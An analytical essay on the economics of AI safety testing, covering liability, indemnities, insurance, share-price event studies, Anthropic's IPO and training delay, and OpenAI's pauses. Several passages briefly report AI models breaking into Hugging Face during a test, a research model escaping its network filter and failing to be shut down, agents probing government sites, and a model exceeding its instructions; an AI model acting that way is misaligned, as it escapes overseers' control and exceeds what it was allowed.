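Anthropic's payment of about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books shows that liability is effective when damages can be large without proof of loss, although the payment had nothing to do with how long the company tested its models. American copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, whatever the copyright holder actually lost, so Anthropic faced a theoretical bill of more than $70 billion. Someone harmed by a chatbot, however, usually has to prove both the size of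 the loss and its cause.

The Tesla jury found the driver two-thirds responsible, so Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Such awards make carelessness cost a company much more than the harm in a single case, although Tesla contested the verdict.

Two American rulings from May 2025 have different implications for developers deciding how much to test. In one of the Character.AI cases, a federal judge let the mother of a boy who had killed himself pursue product-liability claims. This allowed her to argue that the company could have designed its app more safely, an argument in which test records matter. But a Georgia court dismissed a radio host's defamation suit against OpenAI over a false accusation generated by ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors, which costs much less than a month of testing.

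Deployers often pay for everyday mistakes because they have the relationship with the customer. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger C$812 after the airline's chatbot misdescribed a refund policy. But selling through a deployer doesn't always protect the maker. A federal court in California has allowed job applicants to sue Workday for age discrimination because it supplied the screening software, even though other companies did the hiring.

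### Contracts between developers and deployers

Contracts shift much of the loss to business customers. Developers commonly promise to defend these customers against copyright claims but limit what they owe for other failures, often to the fees the customer paid over the past year. Under that limit, a customer that pays $500,000 a year and faces a $5 million claim because of a faulty model could recover at most $500,000 from the developer.

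Tsoy's finding that such a shift leaves investment in safety unchanged assumes that deployers know how safe the model is when they negotiate. If they don't, a developer's promise to cover claims can be evidence of the model's safety. With the figures from the insurance example, promising to cover a customer's $5 million claims costs a developer $100,000 a year on average if it tested the model and $200,000 if it didn't. At a price of $150,000, only the developer that tested makes money on the promise. Tomei and colleagues note that some AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. Such an indemnity is the sort of guarantee Akerlof had in mind if it covers accidents as well as copyright.

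A contract between two companies can't take away the rights of people who never signed it. The European Union's revised product-liability rules treat software as a product and stop manufacturers from using contract terms to limit what they owe to injured people. The rules are due to apply to products sold from December 9, 2026.

### Losses larger than the company

When the people in its database sued, Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so it settled by giving them a share of the company. They now stand to gain if Clearview succeeds.

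Steven Shavell's "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986) analysed how liability gives firms too little incentive to prevent harm they couldn't fully pay for. For example, a developer worth $2 billion might have a model that could cause $50 billion of damage. If extra testing lowered the chance of that accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, it would cut the public's expected losses by $500 million but the developer's by only $20 million, because the developer can't lose more than it has. The developer would therefore reject a test that cost $30 million. It would also save nothing from a safeguard that reduced the damage from $50 billion to $10 billion, because either amount would bankrupt it.

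Such a company also has little reason to insure itself, since its premiums would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. A law could require it to buy insurance or prove that it could pay for those losses. In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that the developer pays for the larger risk while it still has money.

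The largest developers are a long way from this limit in ordinary lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion before its shares went on sale. But an accident big enough to exhaust those funds would probably also ruin Anthropic's share price, so the company couldn't raise more. A small company that releases a powerful model for anyone to download could reach the limit much sooner.

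### What share prices can measure

Economists use event studies to estimate how investors value a piece of news. They calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how much the share normally moves when the market moves by 1 percent. Researchers estimate both from earlier trading, typically over 100 days or more.

On February 8, 2023, Alphabet's shares fell 7.7 percent after reporters noticed a false statement about a telescope in an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard. The Nasdaq index fell 1.7 percent that day, so this method gives an abnormal return of −6 percent, assuming a β of 1 and no drift. The error may not explain the whole loss, because Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before and investors were probably worried that Google had fallen behind. That worry would encourage a company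 to deploy faster.

"Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI" (2023), by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, examines how Italian companies' shares performed when a regulator in Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over data protection. Shares of companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI did about 9 percent worse than those of less exposed companies. This measures what customers lost when they couldn't use ChatGPT, not what OpenAI lost by breaking the rules.

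Cybersecurity has a longer record. Huseyin Cavusoglu and colleagues (2004) found that companies lost an average of 2.1 percent of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach. Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues (2021) found a fall of about 1 percent when attackers took customers' personal financial information, and no significant fall otherwise. Investors seem to respond to losses they expect the company itself to bear.

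### What Anthropic told investors

Investors could influence a developer far more than most customers can. Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 raised $81 billion, the most on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If a reputation for safety had raised the price by 5 percent, the same shares would have brought in about $4 billion more. The company will probably need investors again, since it has committed to spend about $900 billion on infrastructure.

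Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company also disclosed that it had delayed the initial training of a new model for more than a month while it strengthened protection against theft. Investors can learn from this that delays are possible, but not how much income Anthropic would lose from a month of delay.

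Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty lets directors accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but outsiders have little power to make them do so, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it.

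Ordinary shareholders can't easily force a faster schedule either. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board, and a separate company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Investors who dislike a delay can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive to raise capital and pay staff in stock.

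Before the filing, analysts disagreed mildly about what this structure was worth. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because of the public-benefit duty. PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and expected the prospectus to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, so it could fall further than it could rise.

The 69,800 words on risk in Anthropic's IPO filing are a poor measure of how much the company would give up for safety. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares them with 15,600 in Meta's filing, but the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400. A company can owe investors compensation if its prospectus omits a serious risk, so its lawyers have reason to include everything. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's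 admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them. Disclosing this protects the company from shareholder lawsuits but doesn't improve the safeguards.

Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic closely, thinks its filing understates both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he reads it, Anthropic treats slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI.

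### The shares and the training delay

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The shares rose 15.9 percent that day, which looks like direct evidence that investors reward caution.

The timing complicates this. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened 34 percent higher on November 19 before falling back. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) described them as a stand-in for the whole AI industry. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) shows that the shares were already recovering before the announcement. The figures for Monday come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026).

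| | Anthropic | Nasdaq Composite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, November 27 | +10.98% | +2.31% | 8.7 points |
| Monday, November 30 | +15.86% | +1.45% | 14.4 points |

Subtracting the index assumes that Anthropic's shares normally move one for one with the market. On Friday they rose almost five times as much as the index. At that ratio, the market would account for about 7 points of Monday's gain, leaving 9 unexplained. Neither estimate is reliable, because Monday was only the seventh day of trading, and seven days are far too few to estimate β.

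The announcement came out before trading began, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares opened about 7 percent higher. More than half of the day's gain therefore came later, when the delay was no longer news. The prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month. If this was the same delay, investors already knew about most of it before the shares were first traded.

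Other news may also have raised share prices that morning. Weekend rumours claimed that Anthropic had found a way to defeat widely used encryption with AI. The company didn't confirm them, and some experts thought them exaggerated, but they implied that its technology was unusually powerful. Two large cybersecurity companies, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, rose 10.1 and 8.3 percent on Monday, which is consistent with the rumours moving prices. Alphabet gained 7.4 percent after the investment bank Jefferies praised Google's Gemini Neon model. According to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026), several AI shares were recovering from a month in which the market had its sharpest swings in years.

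The volatility continued. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares reached $123.18 during trading on December 3, 48 percent above the offer price, as investors weighed a statement by US agencies that recent advances posed no immediate, widespread threat to encryption. The next day the Nasdaq fell 2.36 percent. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) attributes the fall to a report that Nvidia might file its accounts late and to worries about OpenAI's revenue.

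The delay didn't cause an obvious loss. A sharp fall in the shares would have discouraged other developers from doing the same. But the shares might have risen even more without the delay. The delay also affected a model that Anthropic had not begun to train, so the company gave up no current sales. Holding back a finished product would test investors' patience more.

### Can markets govern AI?

Tomei and colleagues' best example of insurance changing behavior comes from commercial property. As insurers raised premiums in areas prone to natural disasters, owners installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. Those insurers had decades of storm claims to draw on, and a new roof changes little for years, whereas AI insurers have short records of products that change every few months.

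Cyber insurance, the other precedent Tomei and colleagues cite, only partly supports their argument. Insurers did eventually require better security, such as a second login step for staff, but mainly after a wave of ransomware had cost them heavily. Kenneally has warned that they could make the same mistake with AI. Waiting for losses to correct the price of insurance is tolerable for refunds and leaked records, but it isn't workable for a catastrophe.

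The proposal doesn't depend on insurers already having the data. Tomei and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that an AI insurance market would need legal, regulatory and scientific advances, and they want developers to publish standardised information about their systems. This information would help with frequent harms. If ten insurers each had 250 tested and 250 untested customers, none could reliably detect the difference between a 2 percent and a 4 percent claim rate alone, but they could by pooling their data. They would have to count incidents the same way, and a regulator might need to require them to share, because an insurer with good data gains by keeping it from competitors.

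Better information would still not make a developer pay for damage that the law leaves victims to bear. Insurance premiums and share prices mostly pass on costs that courts, regulators or customers impose. BP's 2010 oil spill, which Tomei and colleagues use as a case study of investor behaviour, shows how strong that financial pressure can be. BP's shares lost about half their value in roughly two months, and the company eventually paid more than $65 billion. BP could be made to pay because the oil was traceable to its well and the company was rich enough to survive the cost. Yet before the spill, investors had not demanded enough caution to prevent it.

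Investors who own shares in several AI companies have a reason to care about harm that a single developer would ignore. A pension fund with such holdings gains little when one company takes customers from another, but it suffers if an accident at any of them damages the industry or the wider economy. In Gan's model, an owner with equal stakes in all three labs would prefer the slow common rule to the race. Investors need votes to act on that preference, and at Anthropic the founders hold most of the votes.

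## What AI developers do when safety costs them time

Anthropic's founders have enough votes to delay a model even if other shareholders object. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back work for safety reasons, and they gave up far more in some cases than in others.

| Decision in 2026 | Length | What had to wait | Response by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps Mythos off general sale, April | About two months | A finished model | OpenAI also limits access to a cybersecurity model |
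| OpenAI pauses some training, August | About two weeks, longer for the largest run | Models still in training | Anthropic makes temporary changes to its own pace |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, September | 6 to 11 days (accounts differ) | Training and evaluation | None known |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No date given | An update ready for release | None known |
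| Anthropic delays its next training run, November | At least six weeks | A model it had not begun to train | Too early to tell |

### Keeping Mythos off the market

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would not sell it to the general public. Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source groups access, with up to $100 million in free use, so they could fix their own software first. About two months later it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards.

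Nobody outside Anthropic knows what an earlier release would have earned. The loss may have been modest, since the outages and usage limits that spring suggest the company had little computing power to spare for new customers. The announcement also brought publicity. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, sympathises with people who call such warnings marketing, but he found Fable impressive enough to believe the caution was justified.

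Within a week of release, Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. The US government had ordered it to deny both models to foreign nationals, apparently because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. According to Thompson, the warning seems to have come from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic.

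A developer bears the losses from a forced shutdown, so it should count them when weighing longer testing against faster release. They give it a commercial reason to test for longer, provided that the extra testing would have found the problem. Anthropic regards narrow bypasses as inevitable, and if that is right, another month of testing might have made no difference. The shutdown may also have reduced Fable's share of business spending in its first month, though Ramp's economist attributed the low share to price.

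### OpenAI stops and restarts

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

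OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity as a second reason for caution. The level is defined in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding what safeguards a model needs. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development at this level until it had specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for about two weeks on models meant for release, and the largest run stayed on hold.

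The new monitoring may be a bigger burden than the pause was. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 percent to the computing power used for the monitored work. Monitoring therefore takes up about a sixth of the total (20 units out of 120), not a fifth of the machine, as Constantin describes it. Unlike the pause, the extra computing continues for as long as OpenAI runs the monitoring.

The cost of the pause itself is harder to estimate. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Altman still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would hurt only later releases. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion from April to June. If the pause delayed by two weeks a model that would have raised revenue by 10 percent, it cost the company about $100 million in revenue. Some shareholders were already unhappy because revenue had grown by 18 percent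 in the quarter while the operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was on sale by September 11. The framework had slowed some of the work and led to stronger safeguards, but it had not kept the model off the market for long.

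A separate incident soon stopped work again. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that an internal research model found a gap in the network filter around its restricted training environment on September 20. OpenAI tried to shut the model down and failed. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* dates the decision to September 25, which would mean the pause lasted about six days. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

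On September 28 OpenAI also held back an update called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the update was more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Because customers could otherwise have bought the update, holding it back is a closer example of the trade-off between testing and income than a pause in training is.

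Outsiders have little way to check any of these explanations. 刘 reports that some observers suspected a laboratory could blame safety for a training run that was going badly. OpenAI's public incidents make that less likely in these cases, but they don't show how much of each delay the safety work required.

Anthropic temporarily changed its own pace after the August pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a group that writes safety standards, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of separate decisions. Each company might slow down more readily if it could verify that the other had.

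### Anthropic's six weeks

The delay that Amodei announced on November 30 moved the start of Anthropic's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Anthropic mainly wanted to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Ortutay reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

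Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, presumably on computers that the pretraining run would have used.

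These figures measure different things. A product that depends on the new run could still reach customers six weeks late, even if other research produces dangerous capabilities almost as soon as they would have arrived without the delay. If Anthropic uses the time to protect its model from theft, the benefit depends little on how late those capabilities arrive. But Lifland's estimate is a good reason not to count a six-week delay as six extra weeks for society to prepare.

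*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic at the same time moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment from making models more capable or cheaper to run. That is about 2 percent of its staff, but a larger share of the people who can do such work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Existing Claude models stayed on sale. If Anthropic has a finished model waiting, the release pause probably costs it more than delaying the training run does.

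Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. Lifland expects this to achieve more than the training delay if Anthropic continues the practice, because each generation would start helping to build its successor later. In his modelling, a permanent 14-day wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

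Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the same purpose. The difference between this and Anthropic's 14 days roughly indicates how much more time the company would accept if its rivals had to do the same. He also wants compulsory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and evaluators working inside each developer. He would let the government block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities.

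Some readers doubted that the training delay was a sacrifice. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Neither has evidence, and Anthropic hasn't published its training schedule, which could settle the question.

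### Shorter tests and looser promises

Competition has also pushed developers to shorten safety testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. Testers evaluated GPT-4 for about six months before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. People familiar with the work blamed the shorter testing on pressure to release quickly.

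OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and made the process more efficient. Automation can repeat known tests faster, but it is less likely to replace the weeks people spend trying things that nobody has thought to test for, which is how the late discoveries about GPT-4 seem to have happened.

In the same month OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, adding that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI has to confirm that the other developer has done this, announce its own change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

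So the clause doesn't let OpenAI simply match the least careful company. But the condition about overall risk may restrain OpenAI less than it appears to. Once one unprotected model can help criminals attack a power grid, a second adds little danger, and OpenAI could truthfully say so. If the first developer later repaired its safeguards, OpenAI's model would then be the main source of risk. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause so far.

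Anthropic adopted a similar exception earlier. A footnote in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind what its safety policy required. Version 3 of the policy separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry, and the company now publishes a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. According to Time, it commits to delaying development only if it believes that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

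Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone. That seems too strong, because in Gan's scenario a lab that slows down alone still achieves about a quarter of what a rule for all labs would, although in other cases its rivals speed up.

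The new reports can't fully replace Anthropic's old promise. In the promise, Anthropic told rivals and customers in advance what it would do when stopping became expensive, whereas a report describes what it has decided. Nine months after removing the promise, Anthropic still delayed a training run without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI paused work on Astra largely as its written policy required. The wording of these policies evidently affects behaviour, but it is an imperfect guide to which company will stop and when.

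### After the chief executives agreed

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published the first "We Must Pace the Frontier" essay, in which he proposed a three-step plan. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Second, democratic governments would work with industry to control the pace of development. Third, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Kelly (2026), in *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*, reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who heads xAI, also called for a slower pace.

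Siddiqui (2026) reported a day earlier, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that Altman had already told staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT subscription. A company in that position gives up less by pausing, since it can use some of its chips to serve existing customers. Altman may have been sincere, but the shortage makes his support weaker evidence of a willingness to sacrifice income.

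OpenAI's September pause and its delay of GPT-6.1 Astra both came within about two weeks of the essay, though the pause followed an escape that would have required a response anyway. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it supported pacing through government incentives and joint action by developers. But it also kept launching products, including GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised cybersecurity model that OpenAI's *Safety* page dates to November 5.

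Musk's company signed the White House Accord, which does not regulate speed, but does not appear to have announced a pause of its own. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, Ortutay reports.

This fits the race models, in which a developer can sincerely want a common limit and still release its next model on schedule. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI and said the other leading laboratories would have to take part. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not consider this a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

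### The race to the top

Amodei calls his theory of how one company can improve the whole industry a "race to the top". He says this does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. The theory assumes that a company can take safety seriously and still succeed, that this success will give it influence, and that its rivals will then copy what it does.

Anthropic's growth supports the claim that a company can invest in safety and still succeed commercially. Its revenue exceeded $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion. But most of that growth probably came from coding models, so Anthropic may have been able to afford its spending on safety without that spending contributing to its success. A company with a weaker product might not have survived the same choices.

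Amodei's best evidence that Anthropic influences other developers comes from recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because a small number of researchers can choose where to work, and every developer wants to hire them. Amodei says customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, but he gives no figures for any of the three groups.

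Influence over governments has been less dependable. The White House accord supports outside scrutiny similar to what Anthropic recommends, but the company's market position did not protect it from the Pentagon's blacklist or the order that shut down Fable.

A leading company can do more to pull others towards better practices, but its lead also speeds up the field, as Amodei acknowledges. He claims that Anthropic has reduced the overall risk compared with a world in which it didn't exist. In Gan's illustrative scenario, adding a third lab to a two-lab race raises the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, so the new lab would have to improve the others' conduct a great deal to make up for joining. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and might otherwise have stayed there and made it either faster or safer.

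The best-documented part of the theory is that developers copy each other's safety practices. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. Embedded evaluators spread faster. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and on November 16 OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers conflict-of-interest disclosure, dispute resolution and a secure on-site workspace for the evaluators.

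Rivals may have acted for their own reasons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had AI agents involved in security incidents in 2026, and the accord was pushing every signatory towards outside assessment. When two companies react to the same incidents, one will look as if it is copying the other. OpenAI's August pause also came before Anthropic's changes, so the company that talks most about restraint doesn't always act first.

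Safety practices seem to spread most easily when they take little time. A rival can publish a framework or admit evaluators without postponing a release. Exceptions can spread too. OpenAI added its clause about careless rivals six months after Anthropic's footnote. A harder test of the theory would be whether rivals match a six-week training delay, and the chief executives' statements in September do not amount to matching one.

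Some people who share Amodei's concern about catastrophe reject the strategy altogether. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Adler as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned over safety in September. They presumably worry that a careful company with the fastest-improving models could still be the first to build something it can't control.

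Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small and that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. If Lifland is right, developers could copy every practice Anthropic has adopted so far and still not have enough time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it.

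### A licence to favour the business

Thompson, who writes about the technology business, criticises Anthropic for a different reason. He argues that its belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. He considers the business motive ordinary. Cheaper, mostly Chinese copies of the best American models appear soon after release, so a laboratory may never recover its training costs, and it will be more secure if it owns the direct relationship with the user. Thompson finds Anthropic's actions understandable on those grounds, but he considers the way it justifies them unique.

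The argument has some force because the claim that the careful company must stay in front can justify almost anything that helps Anthropic do so. In the 2026 revision of its scaling policy, for example, Anthropic gave up a promise that might have made it lose the lead, and defended the change as better for safety.

The best reply is that the same belief has also led Anthropic to act against its business interests. It lost the Pentagon's business by challenging the government, whereas a company that used safety only as an excuse would probably have given way. It also let METR examine its internal data, although the finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown.

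But the reply is a stronger defence of Anthropic's sincerity than of its judgement. People who believe their success protects the world can be slow to notice when it doesn't. Outside evaluators are a partial remedy, provided they can publish conclusions the company dislikes.

### What profit alone would explain

A company that cared only about its own profit, but planned several years ahead, would have made many of the same decisions. It would have stopped training after a model escaped and the shutdown failed, because the next escape might bring lawsuits or a government order like the one that took Fable off the market. It would have hesitated to sell GPT-6.1 Astra to businesses, because businesses have little patience with agents that exceed their instructions. And it would have protected its models from theft, since a stolen copy could give a competitor the benefit of billions of dollars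 of work.

It is harder to tell whether safety or profit led Anthropic to hold back Mythos. A profit-seeking developer might have held the model back to avoid liability, save scarce computing power and make customers want it more. It might equally have sold the model at a very high price from the first day. Anthropic gave free access to organisations that needed to repair their software, which fits a safety motive better, though these organisations were also potential customers.

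Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The oldest and perhaps the clearest example is the first version of Claude, which Anthropic trained in the spring of 2022 but used for safety research and did not offer widely until 2023. The company said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT and won a lead among consumers that Claude has never closed.

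Few people in early 2022 expected a chatbot to become so popular, so Anthropic may not have known how much it was giving up by delaying its own. The episode also shows that undisclosed restraint has limited effect, because rivals could not copy a delay they hadn't heard of. OpenAI released its own product within months.

In 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under Chinese control, which Amodei estimates cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. The commercial and safety motives overlap here, because the ban made it harder for Chinese competitors to learn from Claude and matched US government policy.

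The 14-day wait is perhaps the hardest of the November 2026 decisions to explain by profit. Customers would not notice any benefit, no law required it, and it keeps Anthropic's best research tool from the people who could use it to build a better product. The transfer of more than 100 engineers is also hard to explain by profit, though less so, because better alignment makes a model more reliable for paying customers. But Anthropic announced both steps less than two weeks after its share sale, while it was lobbying for legislation that would impose comparable burdens on its rivals. It can also end the 14-day experiment at any time.

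Anthropic's decision in January will be better evidence of whether it will delay a model for safety. Amodei has said that the company will wait longer if its security and alignment are not good enough by then. If a competitor has released a stronger model by that point, a second delay would be much harder to attribute to publicity or a convenient training schedule.

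## Which firms gain and which lose

If a rule made every developer test for longer, the developer in the opening example would still go a month without income, but it would not permanently lose customers, because its rival would be waiting too. Buyers could have the same effect if they all refused to buy untested models. Either way, money would also move between firms, because some can meet a testing requirement far more cheaply than others and some earn their revenue from testing.

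### The same bill for unequal firms

Much of the cost of a safety programme doesn't depend on sales. Testing a model's hacking ability takes about the same work whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. Suppose a yearly programme of testing, audits and record-keeping costs $20 million. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion and 20 percent for one earning $100 million. It would turn a 15 percent profit margin at the smaller developer into a 5 percent loss.

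Published estimates are far lower, but they mostly cover paperwork. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the government every quarter. Officials expected that up to 15 companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on this, or about 333 hours each. Trade groups called that much too low, and one chief executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company.

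| Yearly cost to one developer | Share of $100 million in revenue | Share of $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| About $33,500 (333 hours of reporting at a lawyer's wage) | 0.03% | 0.0002% |
| $815,500 (the chief executive's upper estimate) | 0.8% | 0.004% |
| $20 million (the invented programme) | 20% | 0.1% |

Reporting alone would be a small burden even for the smaller developer. This holds whichever estimate is right, which matters because such estimates are poor. Rinehart cites a federal review in which one estimate of a form's cost was too low by as much as $270 million, and an estimate of the time required was more than 12 million hours too high.

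Audits of company accounts provide better evidence. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required outside checks of American public companies' financial controls. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley takes toll on smaller firms* gives the median audit fees that Congress's Government Accountability Office found in 2006. The smallest public companies paid $1.14 for every $100 of revenue and the largest paid 13 cents, a ratio of about nine to one, compared with 200 to one in the invented example. Audit fees rise with company size because a bigger company needs a bigger audit. An AI developer with dozens of models would also pay more than a developer with only one, so the invented example probably overstates the large firm's advantage.

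Congress later exempted many smaller companies from the outside check. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that when a company grew too big for the exemption, its audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, and then generally levelled off. The exemption may have led to weaker controls. Among companies that had to correct their accounts, 73 percent of exempt companies admitted serious weaknesses in their controls, compared with 59 percent of non-exempt companies. Both samples were small, and GAO warns against generalising from them.

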